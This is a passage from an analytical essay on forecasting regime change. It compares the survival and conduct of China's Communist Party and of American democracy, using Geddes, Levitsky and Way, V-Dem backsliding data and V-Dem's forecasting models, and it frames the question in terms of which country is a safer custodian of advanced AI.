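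Nearly three-quarters of regime breakdowns led to democracy when rulers lost an election or changed the rules themselves, compared with fewer than one in five when a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion removed them. Geddes and colleagues caution that they have not controlled for other differences between these countries, so peaceful exits may be more common in places that were already better prepared for democracy. Most party regimes fell by force, which weakens the case for expecting the end of Communist rule in China to produce a democratic custodian.

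We can roughly estimate the chance that a party regime becomes a democracy within thirty years by multiplying the chance that it breaks down, which is 60 percent, by the chance that a breakdown leads to democracy. If two-thirds of breakdowns lead to democracy, the result is 40 percent. If any breakdown would be by force, and only one in five forced breakdowns leads to democracy, the result is 12 percent. Both figures somewhat overstate the chance of democracy in year 30, because some of the new democracies would fail before then.

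In the earlier example, country B had a 0.1 chance of having become a democracy, which is near the bottom of this range. If we raise that to 0.3 and change nothing else, B's chance of behaving well rises from 0.26 to 0.38. Country A is then about 1.8 times as likely as B to behave well, down from 2.6 times.

An autocracy can also collapse without a single successor. Of the sixteen countries that were communist in 1988, five soon ceased to exist, including the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, and Afghanistan fell into warlordism. Of the other ten, five became democracies and five kept their old regimes.

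### Regimes that began in revolution

The average party regime may be a poor guide to China, whose rulers won power in a civil war and then remade society by force. Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, argue that regimes born of social revolution like this are unusually hard to bring down. They define a social revolution as one in which a mass movement from outside the state violently overthrows the old regime, the old state collapses, and the new rulers start transforming the social order. This excludes coups and the mostly peaceful revolutions of 1989. They find twenty cases among autocracies since 1900.

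In their explanation, most new revolutionary governments are weak because they inherit a broken state. The rulers seize property, attack religion or try to export the revolution rather than make peace with their enemies, and this provokes a civil or foreign war. The war destroys some regimes, such as the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, but leaves the survivors with three advantages. Their leaders stick together because they face a common threat. The regimes have built a large new army and police force that share the party's leadership and beliefs. They have used the war to destroy the landlords, churches, rival parties and other groups around which an opposition could form. These advantages protect against splits at the top, coups and mass protest, which bring down most autocracies. In China and Vietnam, much of the fighting came before the party took national power, but the effects were similar.

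The theory also predicts which revolutionary regimes will be fragile. To avoid a fight, the rulers of Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau dropped most of their radical plans, and they never acquired the same strengths. Both regimes fell to their own armies, and none of the other eighteen did.

In unadjusted comparisons, revolutionary regimes have lasted much longer than others. Levitsky and Way report that 71 percent of them lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19 percent of other regimes. If the chance of failure were the same every year, it would be about 1.1 percent a year for revolutionary regimes and 5.4 percent for the others. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change, Part II* gives average lifespans of nearly 40 years for revolutionary regimes and 15 years for the others.

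Some of this gap reflects the strength of party regimes in general, and some of it depends on a few famous cases. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) leaves the revolutionary governments of Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919 out of its main analysis because each fell within months. Adding them would lower its 71 percent figure to about 64 percent.

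When Lachapelle and colleagues control for the type of regime, a revolutionary origin still cuts the risk of breakdown by more than half. But if they also drop Mexico, the Soviet Union, China and Vietnam, the estimated effect is smaller and no longer statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Without the control for regime type, the effect stays significant even when they also drop Cuba and Algeria. They have reason to distrust the control, because if revolutions create strong ruling parties, comparing party regimes only with one another hides part of the effect of revolution. Still, a forecaster applying the result to China should know that China is one of the cases used to estimate it.

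If we halve the 3 percent annual failure rate for party regimes, to allow roughly for a regime's revolutionary origins, its chance of surviving is 86 percent for ten years, 74 percent for twenty and 64 percent for thirty.

### The Soviet Union and China

The Soviet Union fits the first half of the theory well. In June 1941 the German army was destroying whole Soviet divisions, partly because Stalin had ignored warnings of the invasion. When members of the Politburo came to his country house uninvited, he seems to have expected them to arrest him. They did not, and the regime lasted another fifty years. The army had not moved against him in 1937 and 1938 either, when he purged 90 percent of its top officers.

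The Soviet regime's collapse is harder to use as evidence. Levitsky and Way say that the three advantages wear away slowly as threats recede and the founders die. Soviet leaders used large-scale violence against protesters far less after the mid-1960s, and by the late 1980s they had trouble getting the armed services to put down protests at all. This account is plausible, but it does not predict when the regime would fall. Anderson notes in a review of Levitsky and Way's book that few specialists foresaw the regime's complete demise. Even a forecaster in 1985 who knew the failure rates would have given it only a 9 to 17 percent chance of ending within six years.

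The Chinese Communist Party has survived the Great Leap Forward, the Cultural Revolution and the protests of 1989. During those protests, veterans of the Long March of the 1930s united the leadership behind using the army. That generation is gone, and the theory implies that its successors should find it harder to order soldiers to fire on crowds. But the party still controls the army, its capacity for surveillance has grown, and decades of rapid growth have not produced strong independent organisations. The theory could therefore explain either the party's survival or its collapse over the next twenty years, which limits its value for forecasting.

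By 2022 the twenty regimes on the list had spent a total of about 212 years past the age of forty, and four had ended after reaching that age: Albania, Yugoslavia, the Soviet Union and Mexico. That is a failure rate of 1.9 percent a year, which would give China a 56 percent chance of lasting another thirty years. These figures show no sign that old revolutionary regimes become safer with age. But with only four failures, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 5 percent a year, which would put China's chance between about 23 and 86 percent. Three of the four also fell in the same crisis, between 1990 and 1991, so even that range is probably too narrow.

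### How dictators leave, and what follows

Any thirty-year forecast for an autocracy has to cover at least one change of leader, and usually several. On average, regimes last about twice as long as dictators.

*After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) examines the 181 leaders who governed autocracies other than monarchies between 1992 and 2019. Among those who had ruled for twenty years or more, the most common exit was death in office, at 31 percent, while revolts removed 24 percent and coups 10 percent. Rulers who last that long have usually dealt with the rivals who could remove them. Among personalist leaders who had ruled for at least twenty years and were at least 65, half died in office.

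A dictator's death in office seldom brings down the regime. An earlier study by the same two researchers covered all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime remained intact through the following year in 87 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent after other exits. The researchers' article on Good Authority reports coups in 6 percent of years in which a leader died and 32 percent of years in which one left by other means. An interview in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) puts the survival rate for personalist regimes lower, at about 80 percent. Most other exits happen because somebody wants the regime gone, while a death from natural causes gives the elite strong reason to agree quickly on a successor who will protect their positions.

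Kendall-Taylor and Frantz counted every kind of exit by leaders who had ruled for at least twenty years. A year later, the same regime was in place in 45 percent of cases, a new autocracy in 31 percent and a democracy in 24 percent. The share of democracies was 20 percent after long-ruling personalists and 8 percent after long-ruling personalists who were 65 or older. It was 48 percent after leaders who had ruled for less than twenty years. The figures are nearly the same five years after the exit. The groups are small, and Kendall-Taylor and Frantz offer the figures as a baseline rather than a prediction, but they suggest that an old dictator's exit is unlikely to produce a democratic custodian.

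Choosing a successor in advance is dangerous for the ruler. Nursultan Nazarbayev gave up the presidency of Kazakhstan in 2019 to a man he had picked, but kept control of the security council. During mass protests in January 2022, his successor took over the council and arrested Nazarbayev's allies. Personalist rulers have particular reason to fear losing power. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 percent of them faced exile, prison or death afterwards, compared with 37 percent of leaders in party regimes. A personalist ruler with custody of advanced AI would be very reluctant to give up systems that helped keep him safe.

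### Which kind of regime does Xi lead?

Xi Jinping has led the Chinese Communist Party since 2012. China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and in 2022 he began a third term as party leader with no evident successor. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that commands the armed forces.

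China's regime has a 40 percent or greater chance of surviving thirty years if it is still a party regime, but only 16 percent, according to the table, if it has become an ordinary personalist one. Geddes and colleagues distinguish the two types by asking, among other things, who controls the security apparatus and whether the leader has had other officers killed or jailed. The purges suggest that China is now personalist. But the party is far older than Xi's rule and reaches into every part of the state, whereas many personalist rulers never had a strong party behind them.

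The purges may weaken the body that could restrain the leader and later choose his successor. But Levitsky and Way note that Stalin's and Mao's huge purges did not split their parties, and treat this as a sign of how firmly the elite held together. Both readings can be true, since a party may hold together while being too frightened to restrain its leader. That would help the regime survive but make it less likely to meet the conditions on answerability and removal.

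The Chinese Communist Party outlived Mao, who dominated it more completely than Xi does, which is some evidence that it would outlive Xi too. But this is only one succession, and Mao left behind senior revolutionaries, including Deng Xiaoping, with the standing to take over. Xi is 73 and will reach twenty years in power in late 2032. If the party still rules in the 2040s, someone else will almost certainly lead it.

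### One regime, very different conduct

Most datasets treat China since 1949 as a single regime, but its rulers have behaved very differently.

| Period | Limits on the leader | Repression at home | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao, 1949–1976 | Almost none | Tens of millions died in the famine of the Great Leap Forward, and the Cultural Revolution brought the country close to civil war | Korea in 1950, India in 1962 |
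| Deng and his successors, 1978–2012 | A two-term limit for presidents from 1982, and later regular handovers | Mass political campaigns largely ended, but the army killed protesters in 1989 and officials enforced birth limits with compulsory abortions | Vietnam in 1979, then no large war |
| Xi, since 2012 | No term limit from 2018 | Mass detention of Uyghurs and the suppression of opposition in Hong Kong | A deadly border clash with India in 2020, but no large war |

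Democracy scores barely change with these swings. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and measures elections, rights and checks on the executive. China has scored below 0.1 throughout Communist rule because it has never had free national elections or independent courts. A government that presides over a famine of that size can therefore score within 0.1 of one that lifts hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. A measure of killing, imprisonment and torture would be more useful for the condition on mass repression.

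The Soviet regime went through similar changes. Nikita Khrushchev eased Stalin's terror, Leonid Brezhnev reversed the thaw, and Mikhail Gorbachev liberalised so far that he lost control. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that repression tends to rise towards the end of a long dictatorship and to ease in the five years after the leader goes, especially if he was a personalist who had ruled for at least twenty years. Foreign policy may change less. They expect any successor from Vladimir Putin's circle to keep the broad aims of Russian policy, because the elite and much of the public share them. A new leader in Moscow might therefore bring less relief to a country worried mainly about being bullied by Russia than to Russians themselves.

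Leaders may cause these changes or merely preside over them. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2003) studied leaders' effect on economic growth by looking at deaths in office, because their timing is largely a matter of chance. Growth shifted after such deaths, particularly in autocracies, and tended to improve substantially after an autocrat died. If an autocrat's death can change a country's economic growth, it can plausibly also change how the police behave, though growth and repression are different outcomes.

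A prediction that the Communist Party would still rule China twenty years later would have been right if made in any tenth year from 1956 to 2006, while many observers wrongly expected the party to liberalise or collapse. A prediction that the party would keep behaving as it did at the time would have failed badly if made in 1966, before Deng's reforms, or in 2006, before Xi took power. But China is an example of a regime that survived, and the same prediction of survival for the Soviet Union would have been wrong if made in 1976.

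Even survival is only moderately predictable over the period that matters for AI. A forecaster who gives an event the right probability p still expects a Brier score of p × (1 − p). That score is 0.19 for a party regime with a 74 percent chance of lasting ten years, and 0.24 for one with a 40 percent chance of lasting thirty, which is barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent to everything. With the lower failure rate for revolutionary regimes, the two scores are 0.12 and 0.23. So we have a fairly good basis for expecting the Communist Party to rule China in 2036 and a weak one for 2056. We have no comparable rate for predicting the party's conduct in either year, and much would depend on a successor whom nobody has yet identified.

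## What studies of democratic backsliding show

Most survival studies treat a democracy as intact until the year it ends. Researchers who study backsliding look at the decline that often comes first. They call any substantial loss of democratic qualities autocratization, and they call it backsliding when it starts in a democracy. Their work bears on American custody of advanced AI because the V-Dem Institute now judges that the United States is backsliding. If that is right, the base rate a forecaster needs is how often democracies already in decline have recovered, not how often healthy ones fail.

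### How V-Dem dates a decline

V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index covers elections, voting rights, and freedom of speech and association. Its Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) adds courts, the legislature and civil liberties. *Episodes of regime transformation*, by Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, lists 680 episodes of change towards or away from democracy between 1900 and 2019.

Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021), in *How democracies prevail*, give the exact rules for declines. An episode starts when a country's electoral score drops by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.1. It continues until one of three things happens:

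- the score goes five years without another drop
- it rises by 0.03 or more in a single year
- it rises gradually by 0.1 over five years

The episode ends in the last year with a drop of at least 0.01 before that point. Democracy has broken down if the country becomes a closed autocracy, or if it remains an electoral autocracy for at least one election or for five years.

These rules filter out noise, but they identify slow declines late. Suppose a country scores 0.80, 0.78, 0.75, 0.71 and 0.69 in successive years. The researchers can recognise the episode only after the fourth drop, and they then date it from the first. Britain joined the list of declining countries in March 2026, with its decline dated from 2020. The data available in 2023 therefore did not show that Britain was in an episode, though the current data show that it was.

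### Avoiding a decline and surviving one

Boese and colleagues distinguish two kinds of resilience. A democracy has onset resilience if it avoids a decline altogether, and breakdown resilience if it declines but remains a democracy. They found 96 declines in the 4,374 country-years in which a democracy could have started one, or about 2.2 percent a year. Of these declines, 59 began in 1993 or later, although the numbers of democratic country-years before and after the start of 1993 were similar.

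They then fitted a separate statistical model to each stage. Countries already in decline are not a random sample of democracies, and the second model adjusts for this.

| Factor | Starting a decline | Breaking down once in decline |
|---|---|---|
| Courts that constrain the executive | Less likely | Less likely |
| Long experience of democracy | Less likely | Less likely |
| Higher income | Less likely | No clear association |
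| More democratic neighbours | No clear association | Less likely |
| A legislature that constrains the executive | No clear association | No clear association |

Democracy seems less likely to start declining in a rich country, but wealth may not help much once decline has begun. Boese and colleagues write that income has "zero influence" on avoiding breakdown, which is more than their data can show. Their second model uses 352 country-years from a few dozen episodes, so it could easily miss a moderate effect.

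The result for courts is the most useful for a forecaster because it holds at both stages and is clear at the second. But V-Dem's experts rate the courts as well as the elections and freedoms that define a decline, so an expert who becomes pessimistic about a country may lower both sets of ratings. Boese and colleagues reduce this problem, but do not remove it, by using the previous year's court rating as the predictor. They do not firmly claim that strong courts cause democracies to survive.

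On these factors, the United States should have been among the safest countries. It was rich, its courts scored highly, and it had a long democratic history. Yet V-Dem's researchers have recorded two declines in American democracy, one starting in 2016 and the other in 2024.

### How often do declining democracies break down?

Of the 96 declines, 84 had ended by December 2019, and democracy had broken down in 65 of those. Later V-Dem publications give very different rates, mainly because they count different episodes. A V-Dem Institute policy brief from January 2025 covers declines up to 2023, and *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts those still under way at the end of 2025.

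| Declines counted | Breakdowns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, 1900–2019 | 65 of 84 | 77% |
| Outcome known, 1994–2023 | 41 of 49 | 84% |
| Under way in 2023 | 13 of 28 | 46% |
| Under way in 2025 | 15 of 28 | 54% |
| Bell-turns under way in 2025 | 10 of 14 | 71% |

A bell-turn is a decline in democracy that begins within five years of the end of a period of democratization, as in Burkina Faso, Georgia and Indonesia. The group overlaps with the row above it. Most of these countries had been democracies for a few decades at most, so their failure rate is a poor guide to the risk in the United States.

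The rate for declines under way is lower because some have only just begun. Of the 13 countries that were still democracies in 2025, V-Dem had identified the decline in eight within the previous two years. The rate for known outcomes is biased upward, because researchers can record a breakdown while a decline is still going on, as they did for Hungary, but can record survival only once the decline has stopped. The 84 percent therefore leaves out 15 declines that were still undecided in 2023. The rate for the whole period would be 64 percent if all 15 countries remain democracies and 88 percent if none does.

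Even 64 percent is probably too high for a gradual decline like the American one. The data leave out a democracy that stops declining after losing 0.06, but they include coups as episodes that end in breakdown almost as soon as they start. Brownlee and Miao set sudden collapses aside and count 8 breakdowns in 30 cases, or 27 percent. Adding back the 20 democracies that failed without backsliding first raises the figure to 28 of 50, or 56 percent, which closes much of the gap between the optimists and V-Dem. This difference in counting also helps explain how Kaufman (2025) can write of a much larger number of backsliding episodes that stop short of collapse.

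### Who foresaw the reversals?

Some countries lose democracy and quickly regain it. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) call a decline in democracy a U-turn if substantial democratization follows within five years of its end. They found 98 U-turns between 1900 and 2022, which made up 48 percent of all declines and 70 percent of those in the last thirty years.

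The 70 percent figure, which the 2026 report cites in discussing what an American recovery would take, includes declines that began in autocracies. In 39 of the 44 U-turns that began in democracies, the country became an autocracy along the way. On average, the turnaround came about five years after the decline began. Eventual recovery is a good outcome for most purposes, but custody of advanced AI usually calls for unbroken democracy.

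Brazil and Poland recovered without a breakdown. Brazil's decline began with the impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff and sped up after the election of Jair Bolsonaro in 2018. The decline reversed when Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, backed by nine parties, won the presidency in 2022. A Brazilian court later convicted Bolsonaro of attempting a coup. In Poland, the Law and Justice party weakened democracy from 2015 until a broad coalition under Donald Tusk beat it in 2023. Poland's LDI has risen by 0.23 since 2022 but is still below its 2015 level, partly because Tusk's government has struggled to undo Law and Justice's changes.

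The base rate would have been a poor forecast for Brazil and the United States. In 2021 Boese and colleagues listed both countries' democratic declines among twelve whose outcome was still unknown, and V-Dem later counted both democracies as survivors. A forecaster who gave each the base rate of 77 percent as its chance of breaking down would have had a Brier score of 0.59, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent. Two cases cannot refute a base rate, but they show how little it helps in forecasting a particular country.

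V-Dem's researchers have since looked for what successful reversals have in common, and they point to independent courts and election authorities, opposition parties that unite before an election, mass protest, and early action, usually within one electoral cycle of four to six years. Poland fits the other factors better than it fits early action, since its voters removed Law and Justice only after eight years. The researchers drew up the list after seeing which countries recovered. It may still be right, but nobody has tested it on cases whose outcome was not yet known.

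Hungary provides such a test. It was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán took power in 2010. Its LDI has fallen by 0.45 since 2009, the largest of the stand-alone declines listed in the 2026 report, and V-Dem has classed it as an electoral autocracy since 2018. In a January 2025 brief, the V-Dem Institute wrote that reversal becomes "close to impossible" after ten years of decline. No democracy had broken down, declined for that long and returned to its earlier level, except possibly Bolivia.

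By that rule, the opposition that challenged Orbán in the April 2026 election was about six years too late. But the rule concerns the level of democracy, so a change of government alone would not refute it. Hungary would have to regain most of the democracy it lost over sixteen years. Poland had not fully recovered from a shorter decline two years after its opposition won. A forecast about Hungary should therefore give separate probabilities for its rulers leaving office and its institutions being repaired.

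The same brief named five recent successes. It said Brazil, Poland and the United States had survived a decline, and the Maldives and Zambia had recovered from a breakdown. Two more years of data show declines in three of them. Zambia is an electoral autocracy again, though a borderline one. The Maldives remains a democracy, but its recovery has ended and its score has begun to fall. The United States had the largest one-year drop in its history.

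### The American decline of 2025

The American score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Donald Trump's first term and recovered only to 0.79 by 2023. It slipped to 0.75 in 2024 and fell to 0.57 in 2025, about where it stood in 1965. The country's world rank dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179. V-Dem reclassified it from a liberal to an electoral democracy, a status it last held more than fifty years ago, though within the margin of error it could still be a liberal democracy.

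| Score, from 0 to 1 | 2023 or 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democracy Index | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Electoral Democracy Index | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 |

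The legislative score fell by 29 percent, to its lowest level in over a century. Experts now think Congress is unlikely to question or investigate illegal conduct by the executive. On a scale from 0 to 4, their rating of congressional oversight fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025. As evidence, Nord and colleagues note that Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor. His administration also cancelled or redirected spending that Congress had approved, and he fired the inspectors general of at least 17 agencies. The courts resisted him more than Congress did. Four federal judges ruled against his orders punishing law firms that had represented his opponents, and the Supreme Court struck down his tariffs, though he then imposed new ones under a different law.

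Orbán took more than four years to cause a decline of this size. Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia took eight, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey and Narendra Modi in India took about ten. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger drop in a single year. Five had military coups, and in the sixth, Tunisia, the president seized power for himself.

Nobody could have predicted a fall of this size from past frequencies, because larger one-year drops make up only 0.14 percent of country-years in V-Dem's data since 1789. V-Dem's early-warning lists gave no sign of it either. Each year its researchers publish a Watchlist of countries at least three-quarters of the way to the 0.1 threshold, and a second list of those at least halfway there. Of the ten countries they added to the declining group in 2026, four had been on the Watchlist a year earlier and two on the second list. The United States had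 been on neither, because this method can identify only declines that build up slowly.

The fall in the legislative score may also be the easiest to reverse. A Congress controlled by the president's party has less reason to investigate him, and an opposition majority in one chamber could restart hearings within weeks. That would help meet the condition on answerability but might do less to prevent a breakdown, since Boese and colleagues found no clear link between legislative constraints and democratic survival. They did find a link for courts, whose score in the United States has fallen much less.

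### What the midterms can and cannot change

V-Dem's experts rate the quality of elections only in election years, so the American score for 2025 combines ratings of how Congress and the press were treated that year with ratings of the 2024 elections, which the experts judged free and fair. This kept the index from falling further. The stable electoral scores are therefore not evidence that the administration left elections alone in 2025.

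Several federal actions gave cause for concern before the midterm elections of November 2026. The Justice Department demanded voter lists and election records from nearly every state and sued the 24 that refused. In January 2026 the FBI searched an election warehouse in Fulton County, Georgia, which was central to Trump's false claims about the 2020 election. In March 2025 Trump ordered states to require proof of citizenship from people registering to vote, although courts blocked many parts of the order. A bill with a similar requirement passed the House in 2025 and reached the Senate floor in March 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026), which also cites an estimate that 52 percent of registered voters have no valid passport in their current legal name.

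V-Dem normally publishes its scores in March, so those for 2026, the first to cover the midterms, should appear in spring 2027. They could raise or lower the index substantially. But even if V-Dem then classed the United States as an electoral autocracy, its rules would not allow researchers to record a breakdown until the country had held a national election as an autocracy, and the next one is due in November 2028. A question on whether American democracy will have "broken down" by 2027 on this measure is therefore close to certain to resolve as no.

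In other countries, the longer-run rate of breakdown ranges from 27 percent for gradual backsliding to 77 percent for all completed declines. In the earlier worked example, country A had a 20 percent chance of breakdown and was 2.6 times as likely as country B to behave well. Raising A's chance of breakdown to 27 percent lowers that ratio only to about 2.5, but raising it to 77 percent lowers the ratio to 1.3, slightly below the level at which racing was worthwhile.

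The lower end seems more plausible for the United States because its courts are still fairly strong, states run its elections, and about seven million people joined protests on one day in October 2025. But there are few close comparisons. Among other countries that were liberal democracies when they began to decline, Hungary and Serbia became autocracies, Botswana recovered when voters ended almost six decades of rule by one party, and Greece's decline seems to have paused. These rates also cover only one episode of decline. A country that survives one episode can enter another, as the United States did, so its risk over thirty years is higher than its risk in the present decline.

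### Do the scores measure democracy or the mood of the raters?

Observers who agree that American democracy has declined disagree about how far. The political scientist Steven Levitsky, co-author of the theory of revolutionary regimes discussed earlier, says that the United States now has some type of authoritarianism, but V-Dem still counts it as a democracy. In 2020, Polity's coders put the country just below their line for democracy, while V-Dem still classed it as a liberal democracy. A 2019 forecast that American democracy would break down would therefore have been right by Polity's measure and wrong by V-Dem's.

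A more general doubt is whether raters have become harsher. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked at facts that require little judgment, such as how incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. Treisman (2024) summarises their findings in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*. Incumbents still lose about as often as they used to, and their winning margins have not grown. Opposition parties can compete about as often as before, and leaders have not become better at evading term limits.

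Little and Meng suggest two explanations. Raters may be giving countries lower scores because they read constant warnings about democracy, or leaders may have found subtler ways to undermine it. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) accepts that the world could be getting less democratic only in ways that take judgment to detect, but says that existing evidence does not justify the claim. Treisman adds psychological reasons why people may be too alarmed. Vivid events such as coups are easy to imagine, so people overrate their likelihood. People also notice that a past collapse followed certain warning signs and forget how often the same signs appeared without a collapse. He says he has no evidence that these biases explain the current alarm.

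Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem scholars defended the indices by objecting to how Little and Meng chose and combined their indicators. Gorokhovskaia (2024), writing for Freedom House in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, disputed the idea that its analysts sit in an American echo chamber. V-Dem can point out that 61 percent of its experts were born in, or live in, the main country they rate. But local experts may still share a mood, and those living through a political crisis are hardly detached from it.

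The best test so far is in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues. They collected 26 observable facts about each country, such as parties' shares of votes and seats, turnover in office, and whether elections took place on schedule. They trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, to predict each index from these facts. The training data came only from before 2000, when few people were talking about backsliding. They then applied the model to the years since. If raters had kept the same standards, the predictions should match the published scores.

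| Index, world average from 0 to 1 | Published peak | Published 2022 | Predicted peak | Predicted 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem (electoral) | 0.531 (2012) | 0.494 | 0.553 (2017) | 0.542 |
| Freedom House | 0.586 (2005) | 0.526 | 0.652 (2017) | 0.641 |

The observable facts imply a decline that started about five years later than the one in V-Dem's scores and was less than a third as large. The gap between the predicted and actual V-Dem scores never exceeded 0.048, and much of it lies within the margin of error. Polity's scores matched the predictions closely up to 2018, when its data in the study end. Freedom House's scores matched least well, having fallen since 2005 while the facts imply that they should have kept rising until 2017. Weitzel and colleagues suspect that a change in method caused the mismatch, since Freedom House reworded some of its questions around 2006 and greatly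 increased its number of analysts. They conclude that its index is probably unreliable for measuring change over time.

This supports a mild version of the charge against the raters, but the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) warns that objective measures can miss aspects of erosion that are hard to measure. Scores fell further in V-Dem's expert ratings than in the model for Hungary, India and Turkey, where rulers kept holding elections while putting pressure on the press and the courts. Weitzel and colleagues argue that if such pressure mattered, it should eventually show up in election results. That is reasonable for a study of elections, but a government can abuse a surveillance system for years before the abuse affects anyone's share of the vote.

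The two sides had moved closer by the end of the exchange. Little and Meng (2024), in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, write that everyone in the debate agrees some countries are backsliding. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators published a commentary alongside its 2026 report, arguing that some of the report's conclusions about the global decline are overstated. They note that the LDI did not change significantly in 175 of 179 countries in 2025, and that the lines between regime types are arbitrary. But they single out the decline in the United States as the year's big story and do not dispute its size.

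Rater bias probably doesn't explain all of that fall. The American electoral score dropped by 0.10 in one year, twice the largest gap that Weitzel and colleagues found in the world average over two decades. The comparison is rough, because raters could be more biased about one much-discussed country than about the average one. Their model could not determine how much bias there was in 2025, since nearly all its inputs come from elections and there was no national election that year. The firings, the lawsuits and the thin record of Congress are public facts, but turning them into a drop of 0.25 in legislative constraints takes judgment, and another panel might have chosen 0.15.

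### Using the indices to score forecasts

Forecasting these indices means predicting how experts will rate a government as well as what the government will do. V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset every year, including scores for the distant past. In 2021 Boese and colleagues counted 19 democracies that had survived a decline since 1900. The January 2025 brief counted nine, although it covered four more years. A question such as "Will the United States be a liberal democracy in 2036?" therefore needs to name the index and the edition of the data that will decide it. Forecasting the score, with a range, is safer than forecasting the category, because a country near a boundary can change category when its score hardly moves.

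It also helps to pair each index question with one that can be answered without an expert panel. For American custody of advanced AI, a forecaster could ask whether a president who loses an election leaves office on the appointed day, or whether the government complies with a final court order against its own use of AI. If the answers diverge from the index, the forecaster learns something about how the raters score countries.

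For China the indices are almost useless in this role, because its LDI is already too low to fall much further. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues noticed the same problem with North Korea and Eritrea, which cannot have a U-turn because they never had much democracy to lose. A forecaster who watched only the LDI would see American custody getting riskier and Chinese custody staying the same, even if China began a new campaign of mass detention.

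## How well statistical models predict regime change

A base rate describes a group of countries, but assessing a custodian requires a forecast for one particular government. Political scientists have built models that combine many facts about a country into a single probability of regime change. These models are fairly good at identifying the countries likely to get worse within two years. They are much less useful for the United States or China, and hardly anyone has tested them on forecasts twenty years ahead.

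### V-Dem's forecasts

*Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019) introduced the V-Dem Institute's forecasting project. The project tries to predict "adverse regime transitions", meaning drops from one year to the next across the four categories described earlier, from liberal democracy down to closed autocracy. A coup can cause a drop, and so can slow erosion by an elected leader once it moves the country into a lower category.

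V-Dem's *V-Forecast* page explains the method:

1. The researchers collect over 400 variables for each country and year since 1970. Most cover politics, and others cover income, population, coups, armed conflict and the exclusion of ethnic groups from power. The latest forecasts cover 169 countries.
2. They fit three machine-learning models to the past cases. One is a logistic regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful variables. Another is a random forest, and the third is a gradient-boosted forest, in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
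3. They average the three probabilities, giving each model equal weight. The result is a country's risk of at least one drop in the next two years.
4. To test the method, they train it on data up to 2009, feed in each country's values for 2010, and forecast 2011 and 2012. Then they add a year of data and repeat.

In test forecasts from 2010 to 2019, the averaged model had an AUC-ROC of 0.85 and an AUC-PR of 0.45, both measures of how well a model ranks countries by risk. An AUC-ROC of 0.85 means that, for a randomly chosen pair of one country that dropped a category and one that did not, there is an 85 percent chance that the model gave the higher risk to the country that dropped. Random guessing would score 50 percent. Many of these comparisons are easy, such as ranking Mali as riskier than Norway.

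AUC-PR is harder to inflate in this way. Suppose an analyst reads down the ranking from the riskiest country and, at each country that did drop, records the share of countries so far that dropped. AUC-PR is roughly the average of those shares. A random ranking would score about 0.04, because about 4 percent of countries drop in a two-year period, so a score of 0.45 is a large improvement.

Neither score measures whether the probabilities are too high or too low. If V-Dem halved every risk, the ranking and both scores would stay the same. The racing model in the first section needs actual probabilities, which the Brier score tests better. But when events are this rare, a forecast that gives every country a 4 percent risk gets a Brier score of about 0.04, which looks excellent even though the forecast doesn't show which countries are at higher risk.

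### Which countries the model ranked highest

V-Dem (2019) published a list of the ten countries that the method would have ranked highest for 2017 and 2018: Kenya, Guinea-Bissau, Moldova, Albania, the Philippines, Togo, Mali, Lesotho, Ivory Coast and Kosovo. Five of them dropped a category. In the researchers' simulations, three was the most likely number, and the chance of five or more was 14 percent. However, 14 countries dropped in all, so nine of them were not on the list. Albania was also a marginal success, because it stopped counting as a liberal democracy when one of its scores slipped from 0.80 to 0.79.

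The first real forecast covered 2019 and 2020. The model ranked the Philippines highest, followed by Fiji, Mali, Hungary, Guatemala, Kosovo, Kyrgyzstan, Moldova, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Tanzania. V-Dem gave a 75 percent chance that at least two of the ten would drop. Soldiers seized power in Mali in August 2020, the kind of event the ranking is meant to anticipate. V-Dem's current data date Hungary's drop to 2018, before the forecast period, although it first looked like a success for the model when *State of the world 2019* (Maerz, Lührmann and colleagues, 2020) called Hungary the European Union's first authoritarian member state.

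India was not in the top ten, although Our World in Data, which uses the same classification, says it became an electoral autocracy in 2019. A country outside the top ten can still have an above-average risk, so this is not necessarily a bad miss. But anyone who watched only the top ten would have overlooked a change affecting 1.4 billion people.

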